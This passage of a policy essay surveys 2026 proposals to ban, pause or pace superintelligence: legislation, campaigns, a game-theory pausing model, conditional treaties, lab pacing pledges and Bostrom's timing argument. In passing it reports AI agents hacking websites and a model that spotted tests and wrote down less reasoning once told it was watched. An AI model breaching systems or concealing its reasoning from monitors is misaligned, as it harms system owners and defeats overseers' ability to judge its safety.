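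It is weaker evidence for a permanent ban. The agents were not superintelligent, and one could conclude from the same facts that companies need better security. MeriTalk reports that Meta blamed its incident on a testing mistake that gave a model access to the internet. Sanders can answer that companies which make such mistakes with today's models shouldn't build more powerful ones. That is a strong reason to pause, but the companies might still learn to do better. The quoted messages don't settle this either, because they are a few alarming lines out of tens of thousands and reveal little about what the agents usually did.

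The day after Sanders introduced the bill, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had hacked a website of the country's public health insurance scheme in June. He called the breach "obviously unacceptable", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

### Supporters and critics

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and said people "shouldn't be playing such games". Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking only for himself, expected the present course to end in an existential catastrophe. He called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable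 future", which stops short of endorsing a permanent ban.

Some people who want stricter AI rules did not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Kevin Frazier, an AI policy expert at the University of Texas School of Law, agreed that Congress needs to act quickly to prevent irreversible harm, but thought the bill overlooked other ways to do so, such as having independent organisations check companies' safety practices.

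Steinhauser and Frazier could probably support much of the second half of the bill, which resembles the licensing system that Max Tegmark described in his debate with Dean Ball. A legislator could drop the permanent ban and keep the department, the reviews and the monitoring. Sanders and Casar haven't said whether they would accept that.

### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI has been preparing legislators for bills like this one. The group says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025 on the risk of extinction and the need for a global prohibition. Connor Leahy leads this work, which ControlAI describes as strictly non-partisan. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a treaty to cap computing power, founded and runs the group.

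In Britain, ControlAI wrote a bill itself, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The *UK ASI Draft Bill* would forbid developing superintelligence in the country, monitor and restrict its precursors, and start British efforts to lead negotiations on an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in Parliament in September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

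The bill has little chance of becoming law. The law firm Pinsent Masons says bills from individual MPs very rarely pass, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support. According to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), MPs often use such bills to raise awareness of an issue.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues for acting now, while building a superintelligence would still take an industrial effort so large that governments could detect it and step in. He says that as algorithms improve and chips get smaller and more efficient, the necessary resources might shrink within a few years until nobody could monitor them, and that terrorists might eventually be able to build a superintelligence. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home, make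 preventing it everywhere national policy, and then negotiate an agreement with other countries.

This is a good reason to hurry, but it also means a permanent ban could eventually become unenforceable unless governments slowed progress in algorithms and chips. That is partly why MIRI would restrict research. Sanders and Casar would let the secretary change the computing threshold each year, which would help for a while, but their summaries don't propose limits on research into more efficient training.

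Miotti also argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes the same argument and suggests that Britain ban superintelligence first, then build a coalition of states. The argument can persuade only governments that expect to lose control of the system. A government that thinks it or its rival can control a superintelligence has a strong reason to build one first. The briefings may therefore matter more than the draft laws, since legislators who don't believe in the danger have no reason to pass them.

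### The data-centre moratorium

Six months earlier, on 25 March 2026, Sanders had tried a less direct approach by introducing the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which he promoted with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have liquid-cooled or especially power-intensive equipment.

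The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- federal officials approve AI products before release, to confirm that they are safe and don't threaten workers, civil rights or the future of humanity
- workers share the economic gains, and policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing them
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies
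- nearby communities can reject a data centre, and the ones that go ahead create union jobs

Those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Even conclusive proof that AI was safe would not be enough to lift it, because the laws would still have to address electricity bills and union jobs. Sanders was using construction as leverage for a broad political programme in which the risk of extinction was one of several concerns.

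The bill would not have stopped anyone from training a model in an existing data centre. Twenty megawatts can run roughly 16,000 H100 chips if each uses about as much power as an American home. At the speed MIRI's drafters assume, that many chips could perform 10^25 operations in about a week. Companies already had far larger sites, so the moratorium would have slowed the growth of AI training without stopping it.

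Sanders also wanted to ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws, so that companies couldn't build abroad instead. This combination closely resembles the proposal that Yudkowsky says some politicians widened after hearing from him.

### After the November elections

Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders introduced the superintelligence bill, and it had almost no chance of passing. He was already thinking about the elections, and said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

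On 3 November, Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original House sponsor of the bill, wrote that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* describes some of the replies, including one from a user who claimed to have terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider because medical research using AI might save his life. The bill's sponsors can say it leaves narrow medical tools alone, but the pause could delay the discovery he needs if it depends on a more powerful general model.

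Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. However, Tom's Hardware attributes much of the anger about data centres to electricity prices, noise and other effects on neighbours, so these voters don't necessarily want to ban superintelligence. Sanders's March bill may be closer to what they wanted.

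Neither the Senate bill nor the House bill has become law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto a new version, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. His administration opposes the ban. It also opposes the central mechanism of the pause, since one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing of new models before their release.

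Crowell & Moring expect the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on data centres and the safety of frontier models, and see some support for this among Republicans. They also think Congress may restrict exports of AI chips before the new members take office. Export controls are part of Sanders and Casar's plan to prevent superintelligence abroad, but many politicians support them to help the United States win the AI race.

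## Proposals to stop if others stop

The most common objection to a halt is that whoever stops alone loses to a rival. enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»* quotes Zack Davis, a former software engineer who joined a San Francisco protest in November 2026. He said that OpenAI would take the lead if only Anthropic slowed down, and that China would take it if only the United States did.

Anthropic has made the same argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reports the company's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing.

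StopAI wants campaigners to win a ban in the United States first, and Sanders and Casar also want the country to stop without waiting for others. To try to get around the objection that rivals would keep going, other people propose that countries or companies promise to stop if their rivals do, or if someone finds a sign of danger specified in advance.

### When pausing pays

The objection rests on the assumption that racing is the best choice for each country whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

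The model has two competing states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each can race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe, and one of them eventually wins. The superintelligence is safe if the winner paused, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of it, which is a catastrophe for both states.

Four variables decide which choice is better:

- the capability gap (Δ), or how far ahead the frontrunner is
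- the winner's advantage (W), which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes all
- the cost of losing control (C)
- uncertainty (σ), which makes the better-placed state less certain to win

A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W, and a loss of control −C. When the winner takes all (W = 1), a safe defeat is worth 0, so a leader with a C of 2 thinks the drop from safe defeat to loss of control is twice as bad as the drop from safe win to safe defeat.

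The appendix works out how high C must be before a state does better by pausing. With the risk from racing written as *r*, the two thresholds are:

- if the rival pauses: C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1
- if the rival races: C ≥ ((1 − r) × W ÷ r) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Here B is r ÷ σ, the speed a state gains by racing, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. The frontrunner's chance in that case is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

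Suppose the states are level, the winner takes all and σ is 0.1. Then *q* is 0.5 and B is 1.5. The first threshold is (1 ÷ 0.15) × (1 − 0.223) × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59. The second is (0.85 ÷ 0.15) × (4.48 − 1) × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.86.

The second threshold is much higher because pausing alone does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The risk falls only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival will probably still build a superintelligence carelessly, while the pausing state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%.

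The expected payoffs to one of the states show how the choice changes with C:

| What the states do | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.572 | 0.327 | −0.531 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.060 | −0.185 | −1.044 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.025 | −1.075 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. The objection is right in this case, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When C is 3, each state does best by copying the other. The researchers call this case Trust, because both states want a mutual pause but neither wants to pause alone. When C is 10, each state does best by pausing whatever its rival does, and the researchers call this case Safe Harmony.

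Their fourth case, Subversion, arises only when one side is clearly ahead. If its lead gives it an 88% chance of winning and C is between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader should pause even if the laggard races. The laggard should race, because the leader's caution gives it a better chance to overtake.

More uncertainty makes pausing easier. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for level states to 0.76 and 2.16. If σ stays at 0.1 but the loser shares some of the benefits, with W at 0.7, the thresholds are 0.81 and 5.91.

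If the risk is 90%, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expects, a mutual pause is worthwhile for any C above zero, but a lone pause is worthwhile only if C is above about 449. In this model, taking more risk also means moving faster, so the reckless rival would almost certainly win. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could therefore strongly favor a joint pause and still see little use in stopping alone.

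### What the model leaves out

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The 15% is a rough estimate from surveys of researchers, and the payoffs are assumptions.

In the model, the two states each choose once, at the same time, between only two options. Real governments could change course, or keep developing AI with more precautions. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding countries would leave less room for a pause. They also treat each country as a single rational player, though they point out that an American president has elections to think about.

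The model favors pausing in one respect, because it assumes that when both states pause, one of them still eventually builds a superintelligence, which is certain to be safe. Modeling a halt that lasted for decades or permanently would require different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations someone always builds one.

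Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly see losing control of AI as a bad outcome. They cite open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. These are decent evidence that scientists and the public are worried, but weak evidence of whether Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would rather lose to the other than risk extinction. The race objection depends heavily on that preference, which can change.

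### A treaty with a trigger

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let countries agree now to stop later. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, first proposed it in 2024 and published fuller terms the next year. They are set out in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*

National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and examine each model above it at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings if necessary. They could also require the developer to present evidence that the risks were below a set figure. If the institutes found the risk from loss of control or misuse unacceptable, the country concerned would have to make the developer pause.

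The treaty would ideally cover military projects as well, and it would need to include both the United States and China. Governments would track chips and inspect data centres, much as under MIRI's draft. Unlike some other proposals, this treaty would not exempt an international research institute from the limits.

The treaty is much easier to accept than an immediate halt because a government could sign it without believing that today's models are dangerous. A country that expected AI to be safe would also expect to give up very little by signing.

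The drawback is that this approach depends on noticing the danger in time. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes outside researchers' tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model correctly identified about half the time that it was being tested. When the testers told it that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe.

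Under the treaty, the institutes would have to decide whether a model's risk counts as unacceptable when they can't tell how dangerous it is. If it does, the pause might start almost at once, but if it doesn't, a model that behaves well only in tests could be approved. The Observatory says the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that uncertainty would be enough to trigger the pause. But each government would enforce the pause on its own companies, so the institute most likely to stop a leading lab would also face the most pressure to let it continue.

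### Stop the AI Race

Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025, built the protest movement Stop the AI Race. Its single demand is that the head of every major AI company publicly promise to pause frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same", according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). PauseAI had asked for nearly the same thing at its London march in February.

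Trazzi counted almost 200 people at the movement's march in San Francisco in March 2026. Financial Express put attendance at the next march, on 11 July, at about 400, while Hindustan Times reported over 200. During the pause Trazzi wants, people could keep using existing AI systems, and researchers would move to narrower tools and to alignment.

The condition attracted some people who would have avoided a more general protest. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, writes that he would have stayed away from a march with the message "AI BAD", but that the elegance of this demand impressed him.

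An executive who says that only competition prevents a slowdown has no obvious reason to refuse to promise to stop if others stop, and a lab that agrees doesn't have to do anything unless all the others agree too. The promise therefore does very little by itself, because a single refusal, from a Chinese lab for example, would release all the others. The movement's one-sentence demand also doesn't specify which labs are "major", what would make a pause credible or when it would end.

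Whether such promises could work depends on which of the situations described by Roussel and colleagues the companies are in. Exchanging promises and checking that they are kept could be enough if each company would rather pause as long as the others do. But if each would rather race while the others pause, the promises would collapse as soon as one of them saw a chance to get ahead.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came closest to agreeing, though his answer wasn't a commitment. Financial Express reports that the movement's website cites his January interview with a Bloomberg journalist, in which he answered "I think so" to a question about a collective pause.

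By November the protesters had turned to governments. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that about 150 people gathered in San Francisco on the 14th, with other rallies in some 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin. They wanted Trump and Xi, who planned to meet in Shenzhen the following week, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. The demand went well beyond asking executives for a conditional promise, because a ban would bind companies that had never agreed to stop.

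### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face breach became public, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and the count later passed 1,300.

The letter's signatories warned that automating AI research might speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

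Mowshowitz thinks much of the letter's appeal was that people could sign it if they thought a slowdown might one day be necessary, even if they disagreed about when. The letter also avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown". In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and the ability to slow down is a good way to deal with that risk. They are unsure about these claims but support preparing now, provided the preparations would do little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated.

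Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. According to Fortune (2026), the labs wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would bind every company at the same time, and some way to check that a slowdown was happening.

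Some critics were unconvinced. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "They could just stop." Others suspected that the big labs wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

Sinofsky's reply is fair when directed at a chief executive, but less fair to employees, who can resign but can't stop their company. Catalini asks a good question, which the letter partly answers by calling for an international effort. Nobody can agree to a joint slowdown without a way to check it, so it makes sense to build the tools for checking first, though the companies can keep racing in the meantime.

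In a letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead legislators behind three American state AI safety laws called on the labs to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. They wanted the labs to work together until progress on safety had overtaken progress on capabilities.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI was improving drastically faster because it had begun to help build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He set out three steps:

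1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of checking them seriously.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step by itself. The second is legally awkward because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and one to release better products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel. Amodei therefore wanted government support. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman matched the promise on evaluators and said companies needn't wait for an exemption from competition law before starting work. Musk and Hassabis also backed a slower pace.

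Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

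The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, were not interested. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused, saying that whoever wins AI wins. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

The Chinese suspicion is understandable. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports to China while asking for its cooperation, and Anthropic argues elsewhere that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for China to catch up. A joint slowdown on those terms would preserve the American lead. In the model, too, a laggard needs a higher C than a frontrunner for a mutual pause to be worthwhile. To make an agreement attractive, the leader might have to offer something in return, such as a share of the benefits, which would lower W.

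Amodei's position is far from the protesters'. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The first reason would disappear if China stopped too, but the others would remain. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Mowshowitz presumes that he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei supports a coordinated slowdown but would reject the promise Stop the AI Race is asking for.

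### How far to trust the companies

Anthropic once made a stronger commitment, promising in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It removed that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether it pauses now depends on the competition as well as the danger, so the policy is weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

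OpenAI has a similar escape clause. Rodriguez says a 2025 change to its rules lets it loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them. The protesters want each company to stop if the others do, but under this kind of policy one careless company could make the others less careful.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused training on Astra for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users. Rodriguez calls the pause expensive and admirable, but notes that OpenAI released the model even though the testers could not say whether it was safe.

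Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began waiting 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on the next one's capabilities. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

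Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time this would buy. His group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI development, and its model predicts these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait, which Amodei wants in law | about 2 months |

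For the six-week postponement, the model predicts that dangerous capabilities would arrive only 2 or 3 days later, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks the delay would be slightly longer. His figures depend on a speculative model of how AI would speed up research, but they show that a company can delay one training run by weeks while delaying its progress far less.

These pauses weaken the claim that no company can slow down on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both held something back without waiting for a rival to do the same, and both kept competing. But a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence of whether a company would stop for years, when competitors would have time to overtake it and hire its staff.

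Outside evaluators could make the promises easier to check, but Mowshowitz reports that the labs have not given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race. Amodei agrees that voluntary promises aren't enough. By November he wanted a law that would let regulators block the training and release of dangerous models, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

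### How the campaigners responded

Campaigners who want a ban have mostly treated pacing as too little. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, wrote *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* soon after Amodei's first essay. He says that simply slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide and leave other AI development alone. In that sense his ban is narrower than pacing, which could also slow down useful AI.

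An extra year could help if researchers learned something from it or governments used it to negotiate, so "nothing" is too strong. Miotti is right that a slower race to superintelligence doesn't remove the danger by itself, and Amodei would presumably agree, since he wants the time for alignment work. They disagree about how much time is needed and whether anyone should build superintelligence afterward.

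PauseAI is more willing to treat company promises as a first step. In February, months before the employees' letter, it called the statements it wanted from chief executives "the first step towards binding international regulation". But those statements were to support an actual pause, which Amodei rejects. In November, Clémence Peyrot, who directs PauseAI's French counterpart, Pause IA, told AFP that only a treaty between states could stop the race and that people couldn't trust companies to keep them safe, La Nación reports.

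MIRI's president, Nate Soares, joined the Washington rally for a treaty that same day. Like the institute's draft agreement, the rally called for governments to forbid superintelligence, and a company's promise to proceed carefully would not meet that demand. Yudkowsky similarly thought in 2023 that a short moratorium would be better than none but wouldn't save anyone.

StopAI's demands leave even less room for pacing. The group wants governments to destroy today's leading models. Amodei's plan would keep running and improving them, so the plan would give StopAI almost nothing it has asked for. A conditional pause would be closer, but StopAI does not want the halt to depend on what rivals do or to end when they resume.

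### Whether somebody should stop first

Some of these campaigners think a company that might kill everyone should stop even if its rivals carry on. Scott Alexander opposed this view in November 2026 and named it SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz sets out the dispute in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

According to Mowshowitz, Alexander supports a global pause but doubts it will happen. He therefore wants people to prepare for the race to continue, in which case it would help to have companies and employees who care about alignment. In his view, if the most careful people and companies all quit, the others will build superintelligence without them. He thinks stopping unilaterally makes sense only under certain assumptions, such as that alignment is almost hopeless while the race lasts.

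Mowshowitz answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. He also thinks resigning and raising the alarm clearly works. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic partly supports this, since PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose sharply that week and Miotti says Coxon's warning alerted lawmakers around the world. But one resignation can draw attention without weakening a company's safety work much, and the balance might be different for a hundred. Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look.

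Lifland proposes that the United States be the first to pause AI research. It would do so as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without falling behind. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China would allow.

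Roussel and colleagues' model can't be used to test this plan, because its two states choose at the same moment and neither can influence the other by going first. A visible American pause might persuade Chinese leaders that the danger is real, or they might use the time to catch up. By pausing, the United States would risk part of its lead, and how much would depend on how quickly it could tell that the talks had failed.

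## Why some refuse any trade

A conditional pause is a bargain, but some opponents of superintelligence won't bargain about building it, whatever anyone offers. They may have any of three quite different reasons:

- The expected loss is too large. Superintelligence might kill everyone, and no benefit is worth that chance.
- Nobody may put everyone's life at risk without their consent.
- Making a successor to humanity is wrong, even if it never hurts anyone.

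Someone can hold all three, but each would take different evidence or offers to overcome. About 30% of the Americans in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, an answer consistent with any of the three.

### When the possible loss is too large

Some people refuse because they think the benefits are too small to justify the risk of disaster. Evidence of safety could change their minds, and so, in principle, could larger benefits.

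The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spent years warning that AI could end humanity, now argues that the benefits may justify even a high risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

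His simplest model allows only two choices, launching a superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a safe superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

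By that measure, only someone about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should refuse. But the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much life a superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three.

### How long a delay is worth

Most people who want a halt would rather delay superintelligence than give it up forever, so it is more useful to ask how many people die during each year of delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or between 0.7% and 0.8% of everyone alive.

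Suppose that 0.7% of people die each year and that a safe superintelligence would extend life enormously. Dying a year before it arrives would then be about as bad as being killed by it, so a year's delay would benefit people now alive if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than roughly 0.7 percentage points.

Suppose the risk today is 20%, so that a launch gives everyone an 80% chance of a very long life. If a year of research would cut the risk to 18%, waiting raises that chance to 81.4%, which is 82% multiplied by 0.993, the share of people who survive the year. If research would cut the risk only to 19.8%, waiting lowers the chance to 79.6%. The break-even reduction in risk is slightly below 0.7 points, because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

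Bostrom has a formula for the best delay, *t*:

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln(*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁))

Here *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the number inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately.

He sets *m*₀ at 2.5%, since people who face that risk every year live another 40 years on average. But this is more than three times the present death rate, and would mean about 560,000 deaths a day. The choice makes a large difference. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives these delays:

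| Risk today | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.7% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 12 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 21 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 25 years |

The lower rate is too low for long delays, because the people now alive would grow old and die faster than it assumes, and Bostrom's rate is too high for the first few years. The best delay is probably between the ones the two rates give, which for a 20% risk could mean anything from a few months to about a decade.

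All of these results favor launching eventually, but in Bostrom's model, it is best never to launch in some cases where research makes no progress at all. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum includes tables for people who value each future year 3% less than the one before. In those tables, the best choice at a 50% risk is never to launch if research makes no progress, and to wait 142 years if research removes even a thousandth of the remaining risk each year.

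Almost everyone alive today would be dead by then, so for them the wait would amount to a ban. Still, the calculation doesn't support a permanent ban on something that could become safe. StopAI avoids this conclusion by denying that superintelligence could ever become safe.

Bostrom also cares about when the pause happens, because he expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. There might be weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment.

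MIRI wants the halt to come well before the moment Bostrom prefers. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, so a pause at that moment could come too late. The extra knowledge is valuable only if researchers can contain the system while they study it.

People also differ in how long they can wait. Bostrom thinks that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. The sick would include people like the self-described cancer patient who replied to Congresswoman Ansari. Bostrom worries that a pause might never end if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting. He doesn't claim that his models settle policy, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm.

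### Counting future generations

Bostrom's paper counts only the interests of people alive today, but extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if those future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

On that view, the deaths of people now alive still matter, but far less than the loss of the whole future. The main danger in waiting is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the chance of this is 0.05% a year. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.05 percentage points, a fourteenth of the earlier threshold. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 36 years. If the other dangers total only 0.01% a year, the best delay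 is about 51 years.

The size of those other dangers is therefore crucial. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk of catastrophe when the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it otherwise, because a superintelligence could protect people from most of the other dangers. Even someone who considers extinction infinitely bad has to ask whether it is more likely with superintelligence or without it, so infinite badness doesn't by itself justify never building one.

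In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that it would be rational for selfish people to accept even more risk. The leaders of an AI company could therefore be rational about their own survival and still launch much earlier than would be best for humanity.

Critics on the forum objected strongly to leaving future people out. One said the choice of ethical framework had settled the answer in advance, and that people alive today care a great deal about whether humanity continues. He expected almost any politician to be horrified by a world where everyone lived happily but nobody could have children.

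Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on future generations than on the people they now serve. Another commenter mentioned falling birth rates and a survey whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked the simplest version of the question. Neither shows that people are indifferent to extinction, and someone can have no children and still want humanity to survive.

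Replying to a critic beneath *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. The critic thought the paper should have made this clearer, since it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that the analogy depends on whose interests count. The complaint is fair, because that choice can change the recommended delay by decades.

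### Risking other people's lives without asking

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI. But in *Full speed ahead!* he attacks Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent, an omission he thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset".

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, and the driver, unlike frontier AI developers, asks before taking the risk.

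The argument from consent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Building superintelligence would expose everyone to a serious risk of death.
2. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without their informed consent.
3. Most people have not consented to this risk.
4. Nobody may therefore build superintelligence until they do.

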